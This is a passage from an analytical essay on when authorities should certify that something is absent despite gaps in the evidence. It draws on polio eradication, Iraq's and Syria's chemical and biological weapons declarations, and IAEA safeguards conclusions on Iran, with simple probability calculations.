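A gap in monitoring like the one in Borno limits how much confidence can be gained by waiting. Suppose there is an even chance that a virus has survived and, if it has, a one in five chance that it survives only in unmonitored places. If monitoring would detect it anywhere else with a probability of 7 per cent a month, the probability that the country is free of the virus reaches 74 per cent after 23 months without a detection. It can never rise above 83 per cent, however long the wait. As the months pass, the unmonitored places account for more of the remaining doubt, so it makes sense to direct further effort towards getting into them.

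### Polio's rules in 2026

In June 2022 the certification commission dropped the fixed three-year wait. It now requires a period of "not less than two years" without detections, with the length depending on the quality of surveillance, the risk in groups that surveillance hardly reaches, and genetic analysis of the last chains of infection. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* explained that better genetic analysis and widespread sewage testing could give confidence sooner. Results from three groups of modellers working independently supported a shorter wait only where surveillance was good enough.

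Nigeria had gone almost exactly two years without a detected case, so the new minimum would be a poor safeguard on its own. The added attention to groups that surveillance hardly reaches is meant to address the kind of gap that appeared in Borno. This is an improvement on the old rule, which a country with large gaps in surveillance could have met just by waiting. But it was easy to check whether three years had passed, and the commission will now have to judge whether surveillance is good enough while governments and donors are eager for it to say yes.

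The places still to be certified must also meet numerical targets. An endemic country should report at least two cases of acute flaccid paralysis not caused by polio per 100,000 children a year, and at least half of its sewage samples should contain some gut virus. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026) uses a target of 80 per cent for adequate stool samples. The commission also plans to ask certified regions for evidence about the detection probability, specifically that they "would have detected WPV1 [wild poliovirus type 1] circulation, had that occurred".

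The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus, which can spread in poorly vaccinated communities and regain the ability to paralyse. Health workers in Africa keep finding these vaccine-derived viruses, and the commission took this as confirmation that they would have found any wild virus too.

The argument has merit, but some of the same discoveries count against it. Between 2022 and late 2025, laboratories identified 204 "orphan" viruses in the African region, mostly from Nigeria and Chad. An orphan virus differs so much genetically from any earlier sample that it must have been spreading undetected for some time. Sewage testing is also patchy. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative reports that only 62 of the region's 528 sampling sites met the target for detecting other gut viruses in 2025.

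Pakistan and Afghanistan, the two countries where wild polio is still endemic, have also seen apparent progress reversed. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-sixth Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2025), some of Pakistan's most persistent reservoirs went nearly 13 months without a detection before the virus came back. The two countries together had 12 cases in 2023 and 73 in 2024, as of late November.

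Samples can also pile up untested. In October 2025 the closure of the border with Pakistan stopped Afghanistan from sending its samples to the laboratory in Islamabad. While that lasts, a lack of new cases in Afghanistan is an absence of evidence in Tuzet's sense, because nobody has run the test. In August, Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reported a WHO assessment that counted three Afghan cases so far in 2026. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* put the count at 42 by October, twice the total for 2025, and linked the rise to the Taliban's ban on house-to-house vaccination. Late testing may also explain some of the rise.

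In May 2026 the official target was still to stop endemic transmission of wild polio within the year, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The certification commission had already called this highly unlikely. Even if the target were met, it said, certification could not follow before 2029.

That certificate will cover only wild virus. *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3* (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, 2014) reports that the last case of wild type 2 polio occurred in India in 1999. The commission declared the type eradicated in September 2015, and more than 150 countries relied on this when they switched to an oral vaccine without type 2 in spring 2016, according to *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*. Nobody has found wild type 2 spreading since, so the declaration appears to have been correct. But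 vaccine-derived type 2 virus then spread widely among children who no longer got the type 2 part of the oral vaccine, and it paralysed 448 people in 2024.

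## When gaps in the evidence justify withholding certification

A state's account has a gap when inspectors know, or have good reason to think, that certain weapons once existed but can't establish what became of them. This is a different problem from a search that finds nothing. Because of such gaps, inspectors would not confirm in the 1990s that Iraq had disarmed, or after 2013 that Syria had declared everything. The two cases looked alike at the time because both governments had used chemical weapons, made false declarations and revised them repeatedly. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles, but in 2026 inspectors in Syria found bombs and rockets that the old government had never declared.

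### Iraq's missing weapons

In January 1999, a month after its last inspectors left Iraq, UNSCOM told the Security Council what it still could not account for, including 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent. Iraq said it had "lost" the shells shortly after the Gulf War, and that nobody needed to account for them because the mustard would have decayed long ago. But inspectors had since recovered a dozen mustard shells from an old storage site, and their contents were still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years (UNSCOM 1999), so the 550 missing shells were probably usable if they still existed.

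Other gaps arose because evidence contradicted Iraq's account. In July 1998 inspectors found a document that recorded Iraq using about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so Iraq might still have had those bombs in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and refused to return it. The discrepancy undermined the whole material balance for chemical weapons, which started from an estimate of what Iraq had left after its war with Iran.

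Iraq also said it had made 3.9 tonnes of the nerve agent VX and had never put any of it into weapons. It had documents for the 1988 production but no verifiable evidence for 1990. Laboratories then found chemicals left by the breakdown of VX on fragments of missile warheads. Iraq had declared that those warheads had never held any chemical agent.

UNSCOM could not draw up a material balance for Iraq's biological weapons because it had "no firm basis for either side of such a balance". It had no reliable figure for how much biological agent Iraq had made or destroyed. In the case of the 20 missing shells, inspectors at least have a factory log that puts production at 120.

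Iraq had caused much of this trouble itself by destroying weapons in secret in 1991. It said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of its 1,550 R-400 aerial bombs this way, including 157 filled with biological agents. About 500 were in too poor a state to count. The inspectors therefore asked what had happened to the bombs' parachute tail sections, which would give them an upper limit on how many bombs Iraq could have made. Iraq supplied the information, but UNSCOM still needed to check it in the field when inspections ended.

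The gap over anthrax was the most alarming. Iraq declared that it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed it all in the summer of 1991. Blix told the Council in January 2003 that there was little evidence for the amount produced and no convincing evidence of its destruction. Iraq's latest declaration also omitted about 650 kg of imported bacterial growth medium, enough to make some 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. That March, UNMOVIC recorded in its list of unresolved issues a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

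Iraq had handed over a document about its chemical bombs, and UNMOVIC put the discrepancy at 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February 2003, Blix warned the Security Council not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not exclude the possibility. Nine days earlier, Colin Powell had told the Council that, on a conservative estimate, Iraq had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons agent.

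After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, looked for these weapons. In its main report, in the autumn of 2004, the group said it had found no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. It thought Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992, but it lacked the evidence to document complete destruction. The gap in the biological account therefore remained, even though the investigators could go anywhere in the country and question its former officials in custody.

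Iraqi scientists offered an explanation for at least part of the anthrax mystery. They said that in 1991 they had dumped anthrax in the ground near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and had then been too frightened of him to tell anyone. If this is true, the inspectors were right to disbelieve the official account of its destruction, even though the anthrax was gone.

Iraq still had some old chemical weapons. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991 and many badly corroded. Some of them injured soldiers. A certificate stating that Iraq had dealt with all its chemical weapons would therefore have been false. Refusing to certify was a mistake only if the certificate was meant to cover just usable stockpiles and working programmes, which were what most governments were worried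 about.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than a thousand people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW later verified that all the declared chemicals removed from the country had been destroyed, along with all 27 declared production facilities.

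The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could not confirm that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme was complete. From 2014 onwards, inspectors raised 26 issues, and the ones they could not settle involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. In 2017, Syria used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 20 amendments to the declaration by October 2024, in which the government admitted to parts of the programme it had left out. When a United Nations official briefed the Security Council in June 2025, 19 of the 26 issues were still open.

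By then Assad had fallen, in December 2024, and the new government of Ahmad al-Sharaa was letting inspectors in. The inspectors had information that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Assad had declared. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes some of what they found. Samples from decaying barrels buried in the soil contained one chemical warfare agent, and a second set contained another. In May 2026 a team visiting high-priority sites found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

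Syria corrected its declaration in June. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* lists the additions as a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agent, and empty munitions. The convention counts a bomb designed for poison gas as a chemical weapon even when it is empty, so the find proved the old declaration incomplete, though it did not show how much filled stock Assad had kept. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs.

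Governments drew different conclusions from the discoveries. At the Security Council in June, Britain called them further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, and France said they were only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. China wanted the matter "swiftly brought to a close" so that Syria could spend its resources on reconstruction. Russia said the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that others should check its findings carefully. Syria's new rulers have reasons to blame Assad, but they also want the case closed, and every extra bomb they declare gives inspectors a reason to keep it open.

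Syria was still uncertified when the convention's members met in The Hague in late November 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) that at the start of that month inspectors had found more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons. Syria told the conference that it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. That week it also announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). The Syrian delegation asked for a timetable to finish the inspections and end the exceptional measures against the country, Arab News reports in *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

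Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that the declaration will ever be entirely accurate. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, quotes him as blaming Israeli air strikes and the regional war for some of the difficulty. In Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria's foreign minister also cited land mines, damaged sites and records that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed.

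### What a gap shows

To judge what a gap shows, inspectors have to ask how often honest states would have the same gap. Suppose 1,000 states say they have disarmed, and 300 of them are hiding something. A missing destruction record turns up in 90 per cent of those 300, or 270 states, but also in some of the 700 honest ones.

| Honest states with the gap | Number, out of 700 | Chance that a state with the gap is hiding something |
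|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 89% |
| 20% | 140 | 66% |
| 60% | 420 | 39% |
| 90% | 630 | 30% |

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 states are hiding something, and that 270 of those 300 lack a particular record. If only 35 of the 700 honest states also lack it, a missing record raises the probability that a state is hiding something from 30 to 89 per cent. If 60 per cent of honest states lack it, 690 states have the gap, and the probability rises only to 39 per cent. If honest states are as likely as dishonest ones to lack the record, the gap is not evidence of hiding.

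Inspectors can also be misled by counting gaps. Ten independent gaps of the kind that 60 per cent of honest states have would together raise the suspicion from 30 to about 96 per cent. But if an army burned all its files in one fire, that fire could have produced all ten gaps, and together they would be no stronger evidence than one gap. UNMOVIC's 100 issues and the OPCW's 26 are useful lists of work to do, but the totals are a poor measure of guilt unless someone works out how many separate causes produced them.

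The calculation treats a state as either honest or hiding something, but Syria's new government could be honest and still submit an incomplete declaration, because Assad's officers may have left weapons that the government doesn't know about. Its openness is good evidence about its intentions but weaker evidence that no weapons remain.

### Which gaps should prevent certification

To justify withholding certification, a gap should be large compared with ordinary bookkeeping errors, and the missing items should be capable of significant harm. The 550 mustard shells amounted to about 0.6 per cent of the 88,000 chemical munitions whose elimination UNSCOM had supervised or certified. An army that had fought two wars could easily lose track of that many. The 6,500 bombs were a third of the 19,500 that Iraq said it had dropped, which is harder to explain by careless counting, though a single document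 might have left out some units. For biological agents, the amount missing is a poor guide to the potential harm, because someone can grow more from a small sample.

Inspectors should also compare the gap with the records of states that nobody suspects of hiding weapons. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that its plutonium stocks were 2.8 tonnes smaller than its records showed they should be, out of about 111 tonnes the country had made or acquired. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for 350 bombs. Most of the shortfall probably came from inaccurate estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste or was stuck in pipes. If a well-funded programme with no inspectors to deceive can have a gap this large, a similar percentage gap in another country's accounts is weak evidence of cheating.

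Gaps in the evidence can still have innocent causes under the new Syrian government. After inspectors learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, the cylinders disappeared, and the army opened an investigation. Thieves might have taken them for scrap, or someone who knew what was in them might have taken them. Israel also bombed known chemical weapons stockpiles after Assad fell, and no inspectors were there to record what the strikes destroyed. This could leave inspectors with much the same problem as Iraq's secret destruction did, but Syria's present government didn't cause it.

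Evidence that contradicts the state's account should normally count for more than a missing record, because an honest state would seldom produce such evidence. The traces of VX on the warheads were a much stronger reason for suspicion than the missing production records for 1990. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time, but UNSCOM concluded from physical evidence that it must have kept some of them after July 1991. But such evidence shows that the state's account is wrong, possibly about something other than whether weapons remain. A warhead that once held VX and is now in pieces can't harm anyone. Officials may lie to hide what they used to have, to protect a foreign supplier or, as with the anthrax, because they are afraid of their own leader.

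Past deception makes innocent explanations less believable. Iraq often told UNSCOM that documents no longer existed, but inspectors later found them or Iraq produced them. The papers Iraq handed over in 1995 also showed that it had badly misled the commission for four years, and UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council. After that, UNSCOM had good reason to want evidence beyond Iraq's own statements.

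Inspectors can easily count the same lie too often, though. If they have already raised their starting suspicion to 30 per cent because a state lied, they shouldn't raise it again for the same lie each time they find a gap. A change of government also matters, because Assad's lies are a good reason to distrust the declaration he left behind but give inspectors little reason to distrust the officials who are now correcting it.

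Finally, the decision should depend on whether the state can still produce the missing proof. UNSCOM strongly believed that the relevant documents existed in Iraq. If it was right, refusing to certify gave Iraq a reason to hand them over. But if a state has nothing left to hand over, further pressure can't produce the proof.

In early 2003 the Iraqis were still producing some evidence. They were digging up a disposal site that inspectors had earlier considered too dangerous to examine fully, and had found eight complete bombs and fragments of others. Blix told the Council on 7 March that the work might establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there. Iraq had also proposed testing the soil where it said it had dumped anthrax, but he pointed out that even a good estimate of the amount dumped would not show how much Iraq had made. He thought the key disarmament tasks would take months, not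 weeks or years.

A gap can justify refusing a certificate when what is missing could do serious harm and an honest state would rarely have such a gap. An authority can also reasonably delay certification over a less suspicious gap if new evidence is likely to close it. If honest states often have the gap and nobody can close it, the gap adds little reason to refuse, and the authority has to base its decision on the rest of the evidence.

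By these tests, UNSCOM was right to withhold certification over the biological programme in 1999, because Iraq had lied about it for years and its account was still unreliable. I would not withhold certification over the 550 missing mustard shells alone. They could have killed people, but Iraq could quite plausibly have lost them in the chaos after the war, and the report described no evidence that Iraq had hidden them.

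### Judging capability instead of counting weapons

Scott Ritter, a senior UNSCOM inspector until he resigned in 1998, argued in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000) that the commission had set itself an impossible task, because inspectors could never account for every weapon and component. He thought they should ask instead whether Iraq still had a workable weapons programme. He believed that by 1998 it did not, because inspectors had destroyed or dismantled the plants and equipment it would have needed, and he wanted monitoring to make sure that Iraq did not rebuild them.

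Inspectors had given missing weapons priority over production capacity, and Ritter's test would have changed that. The 550 mustard shells would have mattered less than the 197 pieces of glass production equipment. Iraq had removed this equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before inspectors arrived, then moved it around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

Ritter was largely right about Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the country's capability had essentially been destroyed in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended, so the monitoring was an essential part of the proposal, but there had been none since the end of 1998.

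Syria is a much harder case for Ritter. By 2016 the declared chemicals were gone and the declared production plants were out of use or destroyed, so inspectors who looked only at the known programme might have judged that Syria had little capability left. The following year its air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun. Ritter could fairly reply that Syria had hidden its remaining capability. But then inspectors applying his test also need to know whether the state has declared all its plants, ingredients and specialists, so they still face the problem of completeness.

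The test works best for weapons that need large plants, such as nuclear bombs and long-range missiles, and worst for biological weapons, which can be made without them. It also gives too little weight to old weapons that still work, which an army can use even if it can no longer make more. Iraq's mustard agent, for example, had hardly decayed in seven years.

Even so, asking about capability is a good way to decide which gaps to pursue first. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, seems to be doing something like this in Syria. She says in the Hindustan Times article *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* that the most urgent task is to assess the sites of greatest proliferation concern.

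### Refusing a certificate without making an accusation

An authority that withholds a certificate is saying that it can't confirm the state has disarmed. If it accuses the state of keeping weapons, it needs evidence that the state has them.

The table of gaps shows that evidence strong enough to justify refusing a certificate may not justify accusing a state of hiding weapons. If a false certificate would do fifty times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the authority should refuse whether the chance that a state is hiding weapons is 39 or 89 per cent. But if it accused all 690 states in the 39 per cent case, it would be wrong about 420 of them. In the 89 per cent case, it would be wrong about 35 of the 305 states, which is still a lot if an accusation might lead to war.

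Both sides in the dispute over Iraq's weapons drew unjustified conclusions from missing evidence. Iraq treated the inspectors' lack of proof against it as proof that it had disarmed. Powell's estimate of the stockpile relied at least partly on the opposite mistake, which was to treat missing evidence of destruction as evidence that the weapons still existed. He also cited intelligence about current activity, much of which later proved wrong.

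Inspectors can accuse a state of what they have shown. UNSCOM could say that Iraq had broken the Security Council's rules by secretly destroying weapons and concealing parts of its programme, even without knowing whether any shells were left. The OPCW said for years that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete, but its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, for which investigators had separate evidence.

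This distinction is hard to maintain in public. Governments and journalists often interpret "we cannot confirm" as "they are hiding something", especially when the country has lied before. Inspectors can reduce the risk of this misreading by stating what they know about each gap, including whether any evidence suggests that the items still exist. Blix tried to do this in 2003, but his warning had little effect on governments that had already made up their minds.

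### The cost of withholding indefinitely

How long an authority can reasonably withhold a certificate depends on what the state and its people lose in the meantime. Sanctions on Iraq lasted from August 1990 to May 2003. They impoverished the country, although from late 1996 it could sell oil to pay for food and medicine. The number of deaths they caused is disputed. A survey that UNICEF published in 1999 suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in most of Iraq, and critics of sanctions often cited a figure of half a million dead children. Later surveys found no comparable rise, which led Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli to argue in 2017 that Iraq's government had manipulated the 1999 survey.

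Sanctions that make ordinary Iraqis suffer can be a mistake even if the state hasn't disarmed, because those people weren't hiding anything. The sanctions need to be justified by what another year of pressure might achieve.

Suppose a year of sanctions does 1 unit of harm, leaving hidden weapons in place would do 50, and there is a 39 per cent chance that the state has some. If another year of sanctions has a 20 per cent chance of making a cheating state give up its weapons, it prevents 0.39 × 0.2 × 50, or 3.9 units of harm on average, and is justified. If the chance has fallen to 2 per cent, the year prevents only 0.39 units and is not justified. The break-even point is about 5 per cent. Sanctions may also stop a state from importing what it needs to build new weapons, which would justify keeping the sanctions longer, but a narrower ban on weapons-related goods could block many of the same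 imports.

The same gaps in the evidence can justify one decision about certification and a different one about sanctions. The Security Council tied the two together in Iraq's case, but in 1999 it considered looser arrangements, including a UN panel's proposal to deal with the remaining doubts through monitoring.

The OPCW has separated rewarding Syria's co-operation from certifying its disarmament. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back only after the director-general reported that it had completed a set of measures, including settling every outstanding issue with its declaration. In November 2025 the member states allowed the OPCW's executive council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made". Syria had still not completed any of the measures in May 2026. The council restored its rights in July, as Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s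 voting rights* (2026) reported, while inspectors were still looking for weapons.

Withholding certification is therefore much easier to justify for Syria than it was for Iraq in the later years of sanctions. Inspectors have visited only some of the suspected sites, they have a large archive to read, and the government is helping them. They could well find more, and Syria's people lose relatively little from the continuing inspections.

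The justification for withholding certification depends on inspections continuing. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW was short of a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Dallafior told staff that operations, including deployments to Syria, would pause in December while the organisation revised its plans for 2027. A short pause would make little difference, but a long one would leave Syria uncertified because nobody was paying for the inspections that could resolve the gaps in the evidence, and its government could do very little about that.

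## Verdicts between yes and no, and how they are revised

An authority can certify what it has checked, leave the rest open and come back to it later. The IAEA does this every year for each state it inspects.

### The IAEA's grades

Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which they declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Most also have an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The conclusions the IAEA can draw about a state depend on which of these agreements are in force and on what inspectors find. In 2024 the IAEA reached the following conclusions about the 182 states with comprehensive agreements.

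| Conclusion | What it requires | States in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Broader conclusion:** all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Both agreements in force, and a finished evaluation with no sign of diverted or undeclared material | 75 |
| **Declared material only:** the material the state declared remained in peaceful activities | A comprehensive agreement, and enough access to check the declared material | 92 |
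| **No conclusion** | The agency cannot check enough to conclude anything | 15 |

For 2025 the agency again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Another 63 had both agreements in force, but the agency was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material, which does not mean it was accusing them of having any. Morocco first received the broader conclusion for 2024, and South Africa did not receive it until 2010.

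The 15 states with no conclusion in 2024 weren't under suspicion either. They had little or no nuclear material and an old version of the small quantities protocol, which simplifies inspections for such states. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the old text suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify anything there. A clean record under this protocol therefore provides very little evidence. In 2005 the agency's governing board decided that the protocol was a weakness and approved a new text. The agency no longer draws conclusions for states that keep the old one.

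The middle grade covers only declared material. Iran has a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force, and the only states with no conclusion for 2024 were the 15 with old protocols. Iran must therefore have received the conclusion on declared material for that year, although inspectors had spent years asking about uranium at places it had never declared.

A state's grade also affects later inspections, because the agency sets its targets partly according to the kind of conclusion it has drawn. The agency estimates how long the state would need to obtain material for a bomb by each possible route, and checks the quicker routes and the most sensitive materials hardest. This is a sensible way to use limited inspectors, but a mistaken broader conclusion could reduce the checks that would have exposed the mistake. Reviewing the conclusion every year gives some protection against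 this.

### Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine lost the broader conclusion because, during Russia's invasion, conditions outside its control stopped inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared. The agency still couldn't draw that conclusion for 2025, but it did draw a lesser one. According to the European Union, the agency found nothing that would raise a proliferation concern.

The IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. It estimated that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended co-operation in July, agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for the inspectors' return, and cancelled that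 agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

Some of this was also outside Iran's control, because its plants had been bombed. But 13 of its 22 declared facilities escaped the attacks of June 2025, and a year later inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran says normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens more attacks. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action had twice followed IAEA findings.

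A refusal to admit inspectors, like a missing record, is less suspicious the more often honest states would do the same. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has diverted material, and that 90 per cent of states that had diverted material would keep inspectors out. If only 5 per cent of honest states would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of diversion to 82 per cent. If the threat of bombing would lead 60 per cent of honest states to refuse, the chance rises only to 27 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures for Iran, but its refusal is weaker evidence of diversion than it would be from a state at peace.

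Missing uranium is just as dangerous to a country within range of an Iranian bomb, whoever is to blame. The cause matters more when governments decide how to respond. In Ukraine, an end to the fighting may be enough, but Iran would also have to change its policy. An authority that publishes a grade should therefore also publish the reason, since "no conclusion" could describe either Iran or a small island with an outdated protocol.

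### The board's resolutions on Iran

The IAEA's inspectors report what they can verify, and its 35-nation board of governors decides whether a state has broken its obligations. On 10 June 2026 the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Iran supply complete information on its nuclear material and facilities without delay and give inspectors all the access they needed to check it. The board wanted the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, to be able to give assurances about the "correctness and completeness" of Iran's declarations.

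A week later the presidents of Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that left the handling of the enriched uranium to a final agreement, with dilution under IAEA supervision as one method. According to a Persian text of Grossi's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Donald Trump announced on 8 July that the memorandum was over.

On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but had put off reporting it. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said the delay was meant to give Iran more chances to co-operate. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* points out that the finding predated the war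 and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, not the uranium that inspectors later lost sight of.

Grossi wrote in his report of 13 November that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". This doesn't mean that Iran has diverted any. Grossi suggested gradual steps towards the inspectors' return, and according to Tabnak he had told the Security Council in October that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help. Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* that, at the board's next meeting, Iran, Russia and China said inspections could fully resume only after hostilities ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further attack.

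### What the board closed in 2015

In December 2015 the board closed its inquiry into Iran's past work on nuclear weapons, which helped clear the way for that year's nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. The agency had concluded that Iran ran a co-ordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some work continued afterwards, but it had found no credible sign of such work after 2009. The board closed the inquiry on that basis, without finding that Iran had declared all its nuclear material. The agency had not drawn the broader conclusion either.

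New evidence emerged in 2018, when Israel removed a large archive of weapons documents from Tehran. In 2019 inspectors found traces of processed uranium at Turquzabad, a site Iran had never declared, and they later asked about other undeclared places. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. The agency assessed that all three had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

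According to Tabnak, Grossi told Iran in October 2026 that the board's recent resolutions concerned possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and Iran had still not explained, not the issues in the 2015 report. The distinction is legally sound, because the first inquiry was about what weapons work Iran had done, while the later one was about whether it had declared all its nuclear material, as its safeguards agreement requires.

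In practice the two overlap, since the undeclared sites belonged to the same era as the weapons work. When the board commissioned the 2025 assessment, it also asked about "past and present outstanding issues", the name the agency had used for the earlier inquiry. Iran has some reason to complain that an old subject had come back, but a state can't reasonably expect the end of one inquiry to rule out questions about uranium it never declared. The board had only taken an item off its agenda, which is easy to mistake for a verdict that nothing was left to find.

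The 2025 finding can also be reversed. Just before the vote, supporters of the resolution explained how in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). If Grossi reported that Iran had clarified and resolved the outstanding matters, the board could then find that Iran had remedied its non-compliance.

### Monitoring in place of proof

In early 1999 the Security Council faced a similar problem over Iraq, where UNSCOM had left issues unresolved. Council members asked Celso Amorim's panel whether inspectors could pursue these issues as part of long-term monitoring. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA.

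UNSCOM had kept disarmament and monitoring separate. It designed its monitoring on the assumption that Iraq would first disclose all its banned weapons and inspectors would dispose of them, so the monitors weren't supposed to search for old weapons. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) proposed combining the two. Inspectors would start monitoring without a full account of the past, but would keep the right to investigate "any aspect of proscribed weapons programmes".

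The panel accepted that some uncertainty was inevitable and said that how much to accept was "a policy judgement". To address this uncertainty, it proposed that monitors assume Iraq had the expertise to exploit any banned material it had kept. It also proposed more inspectors, regular visits to military sites, and a list of the stages at which monitors could detect a revived programme.

The panel also noted that the more issues Iraq resolved, the less intrusive monitoring would need to be. This gave Iraq a reason to keep producing evidence, and it let an honest state with no records accept closer monitoring instead of waiting indefinitely for proof that no longer existed.

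Monitoring can make up for missing proof because it reduces the harm that leftover weapons might do. When a false certificate would do fifty times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the threshold for certifying is a probability of about 98 per cent that the state has disarmed. If monitoring would prevent 80 per cent of the harm from a false certificate, the ratio falls to ten and the threshold to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A state with a 95 per cent chance of having disarmed would then qualify, provided the monitoring didn't cost too much.

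Like Ritter's test of capability, this works best for weapons that need large plants. The panel thought the few remaining nuclear questions were no technical obstacle to full monitoring. It was more worried about biological weapons, because Iraq knew how to make them quickly and in large quantities, so monitors would have far less time to notice.

### When monitoring is not enough

Monitoring is much less useful against a small stock of finished weapons, such as 20 filled shells in a barn, because inspectors may learn about them only when someone fires them. Iran's enriched uranium presents a similar problem. Most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done, and Iran could do the rest in a fairly small plant. The agency has not had access to the workshops that make and test Iran's centrifuges since February 2021, so it can't say how many Iran has. Inspectors can't resolve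 the questions about the uranium or the centrifuges by inspecting Bushehr, however thoroughly they do it.

Monitoring also depends on the state letting inspectors in. The panel warned in 1999 that the inspectors' absence from Iraq made it harder to re-establish what they had known, and that the loss of confidence could become "irretrievable". It admitted that its plan was impossible unless Iraq accepted it, and left the Security Council to work out how to get Iraq to agree. The Council adopted reinforced monitoring that December, but Iraq kept inspectors out for almost three more years.

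The new system would, if anything, have been more intrusive than the old one, so Iraq had little reason to welcome it. There were also reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The panel recommended that inspectors receive intelligence but not supply it, except in discussions needed to clarify what they had received. Iran has raised a similar fear, saying that a $20 million American reward for information on its nuclear work could encourage inspectors to spy. Long-term monitoring gives outsiders continuing access to sensitive sites, so the state needs some assurance about who else will see what they learn.

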